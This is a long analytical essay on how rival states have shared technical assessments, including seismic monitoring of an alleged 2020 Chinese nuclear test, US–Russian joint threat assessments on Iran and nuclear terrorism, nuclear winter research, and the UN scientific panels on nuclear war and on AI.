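In early February 2026, as New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang, and of using decoupling to hide it. On 6 February, Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said in a statement that its monitoring network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this finding.

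On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, told an audience at a Washington research institute that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, 720 kilometers away. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion", and that it did not look like a mining blast (The Annapurna Express, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*).

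Floyd replied the same day with more detail. At 9:18 UTC the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tonnes, so nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone. His first statement could leave the impression that nothing had happened, while in the second he said that something had, but that the data could not show what. The second is the better guide, because a signal too weak to identify as an explosion is also too weak to rule one out.

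Yeaw's account of a single explosion also does not fit easily with two events. The coordinates Floyd published for them are about 60 kilometers apart, although positions calculated from such faint signals may be quite inaccurate.

If the event was an explosion in solid rock, its magnitude of 2.75 would correspond to roughly 5 tonnes of TNT by the Semipalatinsk formula in the table above and 36 tonnes by the Nevada one. These estimates are rough because the yields are far below those the formulas were meant for, and neither formula describes the rock at Lop Nur. A test of hundreds of tonnes, the size mentioned in the reports to which Floyd was responding, would therefore have needed muffling, or decoupling, by a factor of ten or more. An American panel judged in 1959 that a factor of about ten was practicable. Decoupling could make the accusation consistent with the data, but the faint signal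 is not evidence of decoupling, since a small chemical blast or a small earthquake could be just as faint.

China's embassy in Washington called the claim "entirely unfounded" and accused the United States of seeking a pretext to resume its own tests, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. China's last acknowledged test was in 1996.

The seismologist Ivan Kitov reexamined that day's recordings in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform cross-correlation* (2026). He sets out three possibilities: an explosion too small for the network to detect, an event that the data center missed, or no explosion at all. His method compares faint signals with recordings of known events from the same area, which can reveal signals too weak for ordinary detection. Other specialists can repeat this work on the shared recordings,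 but not on the unspecified "additional data" on which Yeaw said he relied.

The public evidence supports little more than a small disturbance near Lop Nur. Even if the disturbance were proven to be an explosion, it might not have been nuclear, because a chemical blast can produce similar seismic waves. Confirming a nuclear test would take radioactive material, which a well-contained test keeps underground.

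Washington has since tried to strengthen its own evidence. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had been quietly pressing China about its arsenal and suspected tests (Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). On 30 September the United States set off a large chemical explosion underground to improve its detection of low-yield tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the explosion to the kind of muffled testing that Washington suspects. American analysts now have a known example to compare with the 2020 event, but it will do little to persuade Beijing unless Chinese scientists can examine it too. Herter recognized this problem in 1959,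 when he wanted to hold such experiments jointly with the Soviet Union.

Poor scientific contact between the United States and China makes joint experiments difficult. Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, has been in Chinese detention on spying charges since November 2024, his supporters and a US senator told CNN (Valerio and McCarthy, *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months*, 2026).

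### Why the data kept flowing

So far, the dispute has not broken the network. Washington and Beijing disagree completely about what happened on 22 June 2020, and the United States based its public accusation on data from a station in Kazakhstan that belongs to the shared system. Each government can use the readings without endorsing the other's conclusion. If the center in Vienna had to issue a verdict, the side it ruled against would have a reason to attack the center or withdraw from it.

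Seismic data also reveal much less about a country's forces than the warning-system readings that Russia kept off the screens in Colorado. Earthquake monitoring and tsunami warning use the same data, so governments have reasons to keep seismic stations running even when they care little about the test ban.

Having many stations also makes the data easier to trust. In 1958 Western experts feared that a host country could disguise an explosion by switching a few wires in its own seismograph, which would make the first upward movement appear as a downward one. A government can still tamper with a station on its own soil, but the false signal would have to match what instruments abroad recorded. A live feed from a single rival cannot be checked this way. Analysts can also spend months on a suspicious tremor, whereas an officer judging a missile alarm has minutes.

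None of this helps much below 500 tonnes, where the treaty still applies but there is less evidence. More stations and better software would lower that limit without removing it. The treaty's solution, like that of the experts of 1958, is to inspect the site. Inspectors could look for fresh tunnels and drill for radioactive material, but the treaty allows inspections only once it has entered into force, which still requires ratification by the United States and China, among others.

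## Joint US–Russian threat assessments

A joint threat assessment requires both sides to agree on a conclusion, whereas the nuclear-test monitoring network in Vienna leaves each government to draw its own. Between 2008 and 2011, Americans and Russians attempted three joint assessments, covering Iran's nuclear and missile programs, ballistic missiles in general, and nuclear terrorism. Private experts wrote the assessments of Iran and terrorism, and the two governments negotiated the one on missiles.

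### Twelve experts on Iran

In 2007 the George W. Bush administration planned to put ten interceptor missiles in Poland and a tracking radar in the Czech Republic to stop missiles that Iran might one day build. Moscow suspected that the real targets were Russian missiles. On 27 October the EastWest Institute, a private organization with offices in both countries, brought sixteen Americans and Russians together in Moscow to discuss the dispute. James Jones, a retired general, led the American side, and Anatoly Safonov, a representative of the Russian president, led the Russian side. According to the foreword to the institute's May 2009 report, *Iran's Nuclear and Missile Potential*, the two sides could not agree on what Iran intended, so they chose to assess what it was technically able to build and left motives and policy for later.

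Six specialists from each country worked on the assessment. *U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment On Iran* (2009), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, lists the Americans, who included Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and Theodore Postol, one of the three analysts who explained why the Norwegian rocket of 1995 resembled a Trident. The two teams worked separately and met four times. David Holloway, the Stanford historian who led the drafting, expected it to take three weeks. He later told the EastWest Institute that it took five months because everyone had to accept every word. The Americans tended to think Iran was closer to a bomb than the Russians did, and the Russians were reluctant to mention a technology transfer between Russia and Iran.

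The panel's estimates appear in the institute's press release, the EastWest Institute's *Groundbreaking U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment on Iran* (2009).

| What Iran might build | Time needed | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| A simple nuclear device | 1 to 3 years | Unknown, since the count starts when Iran decides to build |
| A nuclear warhead for a ballistic missile | 6 to 8 years | 2015 to 2017 |
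| Advanced intermediate-range or intercontinental missiles, without outside help | At least 10 to 15 years | 2019 to 2024 at the earliest |

The missile the panel expected in six to eight years would carry 1,000 kg about 2,000 km, according to the EastWest Institute's *Iran missile threat not seen in six years*. That is far enough to reach southeastern Europe from Iran, but not Paris or London.

The experts wrote that the planned missile defense system "would not provide a dependable defense" even if an Iranian threat emerged, and that deploying it in Poland and the Czech Republic made no sense. Although the study's stated subject was Iran, some of their arguments concerned Russia's security. According to Ne základnám's *Iran's Nuclear and Missile Potential* (2009), a summary by Czech campaigners against the radar, the experts argued that the radar could gather information on Russia's long-range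 missiles, that the ten interceptors might catch some of them, and that the United States could quickly add more interceptors.

The panel said it was unclear whether Tehran had decided to make nuclear weapons, though by February 2009 Iran had about a tonne of low-enriched uranium, enough for one bomb after further enrichment. The panel also warned that substantial outside help could shorten all its timetables.

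### Critics and the later record

Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, who ran the Pentagon's missile defense program, rejected the report as inaccurate and based on false assumptions, according to Defense Daily's *New Report By Russian And U.S. Analysts Sees No Iranian Nuke-Tipped ICBM*. The article also noted that the report's authors included critics of missile defense. Pentagon officials said the interceptor for Poland was a two-stage version of the three-stage model already in Alaska and California (Via Satellite, 2009). That is a weak reply, because deploying a similar interceptor does not show that the new one would work against Iranian missiles.

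Three missile specialists, David Montague, Uzi Rubin and Dean Wilkening, made a more substantial criticism. Geoffrey Forden, who had criticized the Moscow warning center, reviewed the exchange in Arms Control Wonk's *More Debate Re* (2009) and found that the real disagreement was over how much foreign help Iran had received and how much it still needed. The Russian members had been sensitive about the same subject during the drafting. Forden thought Iran could make some of its own engines but still depended heavily on outside experts when something went wrong.

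Iran has not moved faster than the panel estimated, and it has no known nuclear weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2025 that Iran could have a militarily useful intercontinental missile by 2035 if it decided to pursue one. In 2010 the Pentagon had told Congress that Iran could develop such a missile by 2015, a claim that Arms Control Wonk's *Iranian ICBM by 2015?* (2010) mocked as "the dreaded could".

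This record somewhat overstates the panel's accuracy, because the panel estimated what Iran was able to do, and a country that does not build a missile may simply have chosen not to. The estimate that Iran would need one to three years to build a bomb is even harder to check, because that period starts with a decision to build one, which Iran is not known to have made. JINSA (2026), an American advocacy group that favors a hard line on Iran, writes that American and Israeli strikes between October 2024 and March 2026 damaged or destroyed Iran's known enrichment and weapons sites. Iran has also shut international inspectors out of most of its facilities, so nobody outside Iran can be sure what remains.

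There is some reason to think the twelve experts agreed because of the evidence. SpaceWar reported that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, drawing on how long China had taken over similar steps, separately concluded that an Iranian intermediate-range missile was unlikely within five years and that an intercontinental one would take another five to ten. Together, these estimates match the panel's ten to fifteen years. There is a stronger case that the choice of experts mattered on missile defense, where some American members had already made up their minds. A panel that included Rubin, who had run Israel's missile defense program, would probably have agreed on much of the missile engineering but not on missile defense in Poland.

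### The same question between governments

At their July 2009 meeting, Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev agreed that US and Russian experts would analyze missile threats together and promised to speed up talks on the Moscow warning center. A leaked cable, the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment Talks* (2010), records a full day of the joint threat discussions, held on 22 December 2009. The delegations came from foreign and defense ministries, security councils and intelligence services.

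The US and Russian experts agreed about Iran's short-range missiles, which descended from the Soviet Scud, and agreed that Iran was developing a two-stage solid-fuel missile, which takes less preparation to fire than a liquid-fuel one. They began to disagree about missiles with ranges above about 1,500 km.

| Question | Russian delegation | American delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Improved Shahab-3, Iran's main medium-range missile | 1,600–1,700 km, with a warhead of perhaps 250 kg | 2,000 km, with a warhead of 600 kg |
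| Two-stage solid-fuel missile | In service in five to six years | Possibly in service within a year, in small numbers |
| BM-25, a longer-range North Korean missile | A myth | Sold to Iran |
| Intercontinental missile | Not within ten years | Possible by clustering or stacking existing engines |

Experts looked at the same pictures and disagreed about the BM-25, supposedly a North Korean derivative of the R-27, an old Soviet submarine missile. The Americans had studied internet photographs of the rocket that put Iran's first satellite into orbit. Weld lines on its upper stage showed where the tanks met, and therefore how much fuel and how much oxidizer the stage carried. The proportions didn't fit Scud propellants but did fit the more powerful ones used in the R-27. The small steering engines also looked like the R-27's. The Americans concluded that Iran had probably taken BM-25s apart and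 used the pieces.

The Russians replied that the photographs were too poor to take measurements from. Nobody had ever test-flown the missile, and the Russians could not see why Iran would buy an untested one. The Americans answered that North Korea had exported an earlier missile after a single flight.

Later events supported the Russian side on one point and the American side on another. The solid-fuel missile flew only once more in the years after its 2008 and 2009 tests, which The Iran Primer's *Long-Range Missiles a Decade Away* takes as a sign of serious technical trouble, so the Russian estimate was the better one. But North Korea began flight-testing a missile of the BM-25 type in 2016, which showed that the missile existed, though not that Iran had received any.

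The two governments disagreed more about what to call a threat. Vladimir Yermakov of the Russian foreign ministry handed out a chart that ranked a "missile challenge" below a "missile danger" and a danger below a threat, which required both capability and intention. The chart classed Iran as only a challenge. Iran would become a threat if it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a missile able to carry a one-ton warhead 3,000 km. Moscow held that only a threat could justify missile defenses, so under this scheme Iran did not justify them, regardless of what the weld lines showed. Vann Van Diepen, who led the American delegation, concluded, "Based on common data, we have different perceptions."

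Yermakov concluded that Iran would need six to eight years to build a missile with a nuclear warhead and at least ten to build an intercontinental one. These estimates were close to the private panel's. The published accounts do not show whether the Russian government had adopted the panel's estimates or the Russian panelists had brought the government's estimates with them. Van Diepen said the American side would have drawn different conclusions on each point. The panel's consensus was therefore acceptable to the Russian government but not to the American one.

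Close allies can also split over the same evidence, so national loyalty does not fully explain such disagreements. Levitt, a counterterrorism specialist at the Washington Institute, writes that before the June 2025 war, Israeli and American intelligence drew different conclusions from the same information on Iran.

### A missile threat with no country attached

NATO and Russia had already failed once to write a missile threat assessment together. In 2002, the NATO–Russia Council, their forum for consultation, formed a working group on missile defense. Its experts compiled a common glossary and discussed the nature of the threat, and from 2003 officers from both sides ran computer exercises together (Weitz, *Illusive Visions and Practical Realities*, 2010). But work on the threat assessment collapsed in 2004 for lack of consensus, according to a leaked cable from the U.S. Mission to NATO (2007).

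Anders Fogh Rasmussen, NATO's secretary-general from 2009, proposed trying again with a joint review of common threats. The leaders of the 28 allies and Russia endorsed the review at a summit in Lisbon on 20 November 2010. They had also "agreed on a joint ballistic missile threat assessment", as the NATO-Russia Council (2010) put it, but their statement did not name any country as the source of the missiles. Russia had balked at naming Iran, according to the International Relations and Security Network, a Swiss research service. The drafters therefore put off the questions of where missile threats came from and how to deal with them. Stabroek News' *Russia to cooperate on missile defence* (2010) reported that NATO had just dropped Iran's name from its own summit statement to win over Turkey.

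A Moscow journalist asked Rasmussen whether the two sides now agreed about Iran. He replied that they had a joint assessment, and that countries in different places would naturally sometimes assess the actual threat differently, according to NATO's transcript (2010). These statements are hard to reconcile. The Russian analyst Alexander Konovalov said more bluntly in The Moscow Times (2010) that Washington saw Iran as an almost immediate danger, while Moscow thought long-range Iranian missiles were years away.

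The leaders at Lisbon also ordered a joint analysis of how they might cooperate on missile defense, with a progress review due in June 2011. The analysis was to cover what each side could contribute, how the systems might connect and who would pay, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Approves Expanded Missile Defense*. The talks stalled, which a 2011 article from Harvard's Belfer Center attributed to differing views of the threat and differing interests.

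Differing interests seem the more important cause. A few months before Lisbon, Weitz thought Russian officials were coming around to the Western view of Iran, but he still expected cooperation to fail over control. An interceptor crew has minutes to fire, so Western commanders would never accept a system that needed Russian permission, and Russia would not join one it could not influence. Each side would also have to show the other its weak points, and NATO governments feared that what Russia learned might reach Iran, North Korea or China. Even the NATO allies, who trusted one another far more, had worked for over ten years on a common missile defense without deploying one.

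At Lisbon, Medvedev said Russia would either take part fully and share in decisions or not take part at all, SpaceWar reported. Rasmussen was offering two separate systems that exchanged information.

### Nuclear terrorism

US and Russian experts found it easier to agree about terrorists. On 6 June 2011, after nearly a year's work, the Belfer Center and the Institute for US and Canadian Studies, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, published *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Mowatt-Larssen et al., 2011). The assessment concluded that the threat was real and urgent, and that a technically skilled group could plausibly make and set off a crude nuclear bomb if it obtained enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium. It recommended better protection of these materials, more police and intelligence work against smuggling, and stronger security for nuclear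 plants and radioactive sources.

The terrorism study's main argument was that a nuclear explosion in a city would do so much harm that even a small probability justified urgent action. Experts who put the yearly chance of an attack at 1 percent and experts who put it at 0.01 percent could both accept this. The Iran panel, by contrast, had to agree on estimates in years, and the officials in December 2009 argued over figures in kilograms and kilometers. The terrorism study is therefore weaker evidence that American and Russian experts see a danger alike.

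The choice of participants helped here too. Russia Matters notes that the Russian authors included a retired colonel general and a retired colonel. The project also drew on the Elbe Group, which brings together former members of the CIA and its Russian counterparts. These participants had spent their careers guarding against nuclear theft or planning for nuclear war, and had already chosen to keep talking to the other side, so they probably needed little persuading that the danger was serious.

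The choice of case studies also suited both governments. Bunn and colleagues studied both al-Qaeda, which had attacked the United States, and armed groups from the North Caucasus, which had attacked Russia. Both had said they wanted nuclear weapons and had tried to get them. According to Bunn and colleagues, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was the only other group known to have sought them systematically.

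### Judging third parties and judging each other

All three assessments concerned the weapons of third countries. Rivals agree more readily about a third party than about each other, because neither side has to admit anything or accept an accusation. A shared enemy also gives both a practical reason to get the estimate right. Vladimir Nazarov, who led the Russian delegation in December 2009, pointed out that overestimating or underestimating the threat was dangerous because either error could lead governments to the wrong decisions.

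The advantage shrinks when the third party has ties to one of the rivals. Russian technology in Iranian missiles was awkward for the Russian scientists in 2009. That December, Russian officials raised the security of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Van Diepen, whose government was helping Pakistan protect them, steered the subject into other diplomatic channels. Even terrorism was not an entirely neutral subject. Gard, a retired American general, pointed out that the United States and Russia held about 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons and weapons-grade material, so terrorists would most likely steal from one of the two. Shortly after the 2011 report appeared, Obama renewed a national emergency over the large stocks of poorly secured material in Russia.

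When NATO and Russia did put a judgment of each other in writing, it was the sentence at Lisbon that they posed no threat to one another. That same year Russia's new military doctrine had listed NATO as a main source of external military threats, according to a Belfer Center article. (The doctrine's word was actually "dangers", which Russian officials rank below threats, as on Yermakov's chart. Moscow could therefore sign both texts with a clear conscience.)

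Technical experts also divided by nationality, as the seismologists had in 1959, even though a rocket's speed and an interceptor's range are matters of physics and in principle easier to settle than Iran's plans for 2020. In 2012 Russian officers presented calculations to show that NATO's missile shield would eventually be able to stop Russia's long-range missiles. Alexander Vershbow, NATO's deputy secretary-general, answered that the calculations wrongly assumed NATO could hit a Russian rocket before it had burned its fuel, and that the alliance would need twenty times as many interceptors. The Moscow Times reported that Nikolai Makarov, chief of the Russian General Staff, repeated the Russian conclusion anyway.

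### Whether agreement changed policy

The private Iran panel has the strongest claim to have influenced policy. In February 2009 the institute presented its main conclusions to senior Russian officials and to James Jones, who had led the American side in 2007 and was now Obama's national security adviser. In September Obama canceled the Polish and Czech sites. According to the institute, the Wall Street Journal reported that the study played a role in the decision, and Holloway called the decision and its framing very close to the panel's conclusion.

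The panel's influence was probably modest, but its study seems to have strengthened an argument already under way inside the administration. Jones had favored such a study before he joined the government, so he was receptive to the panel's report. The Arms Control Association's *Evaluating the Latest Iranian ICBM Threat Assessment* found that official US estimates of when Iran could have an intercontinental missile had only moved later over the previous decade. Obama's case rested on the more immediate danger of medium-range missiles.

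Obama also accepted only part of the advice. He replaced the canceled sites with smaller interceptors, first on ships in the Mediterranean with a radar in Turkey, and planned to put them on land in Romania and Poland in later phases (Pifer 2016). Russian officials at first found this plan less threatening than Bush's, but they soon demanded guarantees that the new interceptors would never weaken Russia's nuclear forces. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said that in defense matters "potential is what really counts, not good intentions and promises" (quoted in Eurasia Review's *Russia*). Because this objection was about what the interceptors might be able to do, no assessment of Iran could answer it.

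The terrorism study followed policy more than it shaped it. World leaders had held the first nuclear security summit in Washington in 2010, a year before the study came out. In 2011 former American and Russian officials held a tabletop exercise in Moscow on a nuclear terrorism crisis, which showed significant differences between the two sides, according to Defense One's *New Report Says Russia, U.S. Must Do More to Prevent Nuclear Terrorism* (2013). The study's sponsors published follow-up recommendations in 2013, partly in response to the exercise. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and stayed away from the last summit in 2016.

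## Scientific assessments written by experts from rival states

In the 1980s, American and Soviet scientists studied how their own governments' nuclear weapons would affect the climate, whereas the American and Russian experts who wrote about Iran and terrorism assessed other people's weapons. The climate work was easier in one way, because smoke from a nuclear war would harm both sides and neither had to accuse the other of anything. But the findings were also directly relevant to each side's war plans.

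### Nuclear winter

The idea of nuclear winter came from two Western papers. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that bombed cities and forests would burn and fill the air with smoke. In December 1983 five American scientists, including Richard Turco and the astronomer Carl Sagan, published estimates of the cooling that would follow.

Sooty smoke absorbs sunlight, so the air high up warms while the ground below cools. Warm air above cold air is stable, which suppresses the rising currents that produce rain. With less rain to wash it out, the smoke lasts longer. The heated smoke also rises, and some of it can reach the stratosphere, where there is no rain.

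A simple formula shows how much depends on the amount of smoke:

share of sunlight that passes straight through = e^(−kM/A)

Suppose, for illustration, that each gram of smoke blocks 5 square meters of sunlight. If 150 million tonnes of smoke spread evenly over the northern hemisphere, about 5 percent of the sunlight would get through. With 15 million tonnes, about 75 percent would. Nobody knows how much would burn in a nuclear war, and that amount largely determines whether the summer would be freezing or only dim.

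The American model of 1983 treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no winds or oceans. In its simulations, a war of several thousand megatons lowered land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. The same year, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' computing center ran a three-dimensional global model and also found severe cooling inland. Aleksandrov presented the results in Washington that autumn.

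The Soviet result was only partly independent of the Western work, because the Soviet scientists had adapted an American climate model and used Western smoke estimates. It supported the claim that the estimated amount of smoke would cause severe cooling, but it could not show that a war would produce that much smoke.

The US government privately reached similar results. An internal 1983 study, which the National Security Archive obtained and Portside republished in part, found that a nuclear exchange could cool continental land by up to 30°C. In February 1984, officials at the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for weapons effects, gave a briefing on "atmospheric trauma" (National Security Archive, 2022).

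The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international scientific body with a vice-president from the Soviet Academy, published the shared assessment *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* in two volumes in 1985. No government approved the text. The work was voluntary, and grants paid for travel, workshops and assistance, according to the foreword.

Soviet scientists contributed, but none of the eleven principal authors named in the foreword was Soviet. Crutzen, Turco and Thomas Ackerman, who had each helped write one of the two original papers, were among the six responsible for the climate volume. They were assessing their own hypothesis, but they did not simply repeat their earlier results. According to SCOPE's summary, they tried to avoid both minimum and worst cases and find a "middle ground". They judged that severe cooling was a clear possibility but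 that large uncertainties remained. The second volume found that failed harvests and broken food supplies could harm more people worldwide than the explosions themselves, including people in countries that took no part in the war.

Later models lowered the estimated cooling, then partly restored it. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, American climate scientists whose model included the heat stored in the oceans, found summer cooling of about 10 to 15°C lasting for weeks, which some called a nuclear autumn. The original American group lowered its figures in 1990. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Stenchikov, who had by then left Russia, used a modern climate model and found that 150 million tonnes of smoke would cool the planet by an average of 7 to 8°C for years. This was less than the early figures for land, but the cooling lasted far longer.

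Scientists still disagree about how much smoke from a nuclear war would change the climate. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated that fires after a regional war would not lift enough soot high into the atmosphere to change the climate much. Robock maintains that even a war between India and Pakistan could change the climate more than anything in recorded history, according to Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026). In the 1980s, *Nuclear winter*, from the American research institute RAND, predicted that further study would probably both confirm and contradict the original findings without settling the issue.

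### Did it change the leaders' minds?

The best evidence that nuclear winter research influenced policy comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who said in a 2000 interview that models by Russian and American scientists had been "a great stimulus" to act. In a 1985 newspaper interview, Ronald Reagan compared nuclear winter with volcanic eruptions that had left the world without a summer, and called it "theoretically possible". In the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an American expert committee wrote that public concern about the consequences of nuclear war had spurred diplomatic efforts to limit the weapons, but this claim covers the whole Cold War, not just the climate research.

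Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Reagan had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, more than a year before the first temperature estimates. A 1985 report for the Pentagon examined whether nuclear winter should change strategy and targeting, but it was not official policy. A spokesman for the US civil defense agency admitted that the agency had not considered the long-range implications, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*.

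The CIA's 1984 assessment *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* concluded that the Soviet leaders' private views were unknown, even though American intelligence had a good source in a Soviet scientist who had recently defected. The theory was also useful to Moscow in its campaign against new American missiles in Europe, and the Pentagon paid for a study of how the Soviets were exploiting it. Gorbachev's testimony is harder to dismiss because that campaign was over by the time he gave it in 2000. But he was recalling events from some fifteen years earlier, and the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident had also taught him about radiation and disaster.

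The research probably strengthened a belief both men already held, and gave them an argument to use with others. There is little sign that it changed military plans, but American officials kept studying the subject. A 1988 interagency study projected "severe disruption" of food production, processing and distribution.

### The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war

The United Nations last studied the effects of nuclear war in 1988. In 2023 the scientific advisers to the treaty banning nuclear weapons recommended a new study, according to Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025). Ireland and New Zealand took the proposal to the General Assembly, which created the Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War on 24 December 2024.

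The UN General Assembly resolution *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) requires the panel to examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, from the local to the planetary scale and over days, weeks and decades. The panel must also identify where scientists agree and where they need more research. Its 21 unpaid members serve in a personal capacity, work by peer review and must remain free from political influence. Governments, institutions and individuals could nominate candidates, and the secretary-general chose the members. The resolution does not provide for governments to approve the panel's report.

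All three countries that voted against the panel had nuclear weapons. The table combines the UN General Assembly's record of the final vote with the earlier committee vote reported in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war* (Diaz-Maurin, 2024).

| Nuclear-armed state | Committee vote, autumn 2024 | General Assembly, 24 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | No | No |
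| France | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No |
| United States | Abstained | No vote recorded |
| India | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained |
| All states (yes–no–abstained) | 144–3–30 | 136–3–29 |

The British ambassador, David Riley, gave his government's reasons for opposing the panel in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*. He said the world had known the facts since at least 1968 and a panel could not produce new evidence or advance disarmament. He called its objectives ill-defined and objected to the cost. He is right that no finding is likely to make nuclear war look acceptable. His claim that there is nothing to learn is much weaker, because experts still disagree about whether a regional nuclear war would cause a global famine or mainly a regional catastrophe.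 The cost objection is also weak, since the members are volunteers and the resolution provided for at most ten days of consultations in each of two years. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, saw "no good rationale" for refusing such a study.

Nuclear-armed governments have a better reason for caution, which Riley did not give. The idea came from advisers to a treaty that all of these governments reject, and some supporters expect the science to serve disarmament. According to The Japan Times, Masao Tomonaga, a panel member who survived the Nagasaki bomb, told reporters that he hoped to influence the nuclear states and that a world without nuclear weapons was impossible without abandoning deterrence. He is entitled to that view, but a government that relies on deterrence can easily quote him against the report when it appears.

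The panel's membership partly addresses this worry. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos and Zhao Wuwen of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Stenchikov, who ran the Soviet model more than forty years ago, is also a member and is now a professor emeritus in Saudi Arabia. The panel includes scientists from American and Chinese weapons laboratories, but no member's listed post is at a Russian institution, although Russia has the largest nuclear arsenal.

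The panel first met on 4 and 5 September 2025 and chose Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist, as its chair. In *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025), she told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the panel had set up three working groups, on physical effects, on direct harm to people and ecosystems, and on knock-on effects such as failing trade and government. The working groups meet every two or three weeks. In April 2026, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that governments had nominated some members and others had applied themselves (*Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). She also spoke of twenty members, one fewer than the original number, without explaining the difference.

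The panel scheduled another session in Geneva for 14 to 18 September 2026, according to UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026). Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) shows that the panel's work was still under way in early November. The General Assembly will consider the final report in 2027.

### Two scientific reports on AI

At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments commissioned a similar report on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose artificial intelligence, the kind that can do many different tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

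More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second edition of the report. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, each nominated one person to an advisory panel. The advisers could comment, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content, according to the report. China backed both editions. The United States took part in the first but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when the second was published.

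When experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes their differing views. The 2025 edition reported that some experts considered losing control of an AI system implausible, some considered it likely, and some considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues set out economists' opposing views on whether new jobs would replace those lost to automation. This approach accurately shows ministers the range of expert opinion, but gives them no single probability to act on. It also lets people with incompatible views sign the same document, as the 2011 study of nuclear terrorism did.

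The General Assembly created a second body in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as independent of governments, companies and institutions. The secretary-general chose the candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China and Russia voted in favor, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel still includes two American and two Chinese experts, because its rules allow up to two members of any nationality and do not require a government's consent.

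The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also covers the economy, the environment, human rights and child safety. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, released the report on 1 July 2026. They called it a common baseline for all governments, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The panel has no regulatory role.

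António Guterres, the secretary-general, introduced the panel as the first global and fully independent scientific body of its kind (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)). The earlier report already had independent writers and advisers from 29 countries, so the panel differs mainly in that it answers to every UN member state. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, so agreement between them would not amount to two independent judgments.

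China has supported both AI assessments and the nuclear panel. In 2026 the United States endorsed neither AI assessment, although it has since agreed to talk to China directly about AI incidents. China gives up little by supporting these bodies, because none of them can inspect a Chinese laboratory or missile base, and a general assessment of risks does not accuse any country. Still, the endorsement makes it politically safer for Chinese scientists to take part. Within a week of the UN report, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) discussed how to implement it.

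### Who approves the text

In the AI reports and the UN nuclear panel, the authors decide the wording. The main alternative is the procedure of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Scientists write its long reports, but government delegates must approve the short summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the long report.

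| Assessment | Who chooses the authors | Who approves the wording | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE study, 1985 | Scientific bodies | Authors | Two to three years |
| IPCC summaries, sixth cycle | IPCC, from government and observer nominations | Governments, line by line | About eight years for the full cycle |
| UN nuclear panel | UN secretary-general | Members | Nearly three years, if it reports on time |
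| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Chair and a British-hosted secretariat | Authors | About a year |
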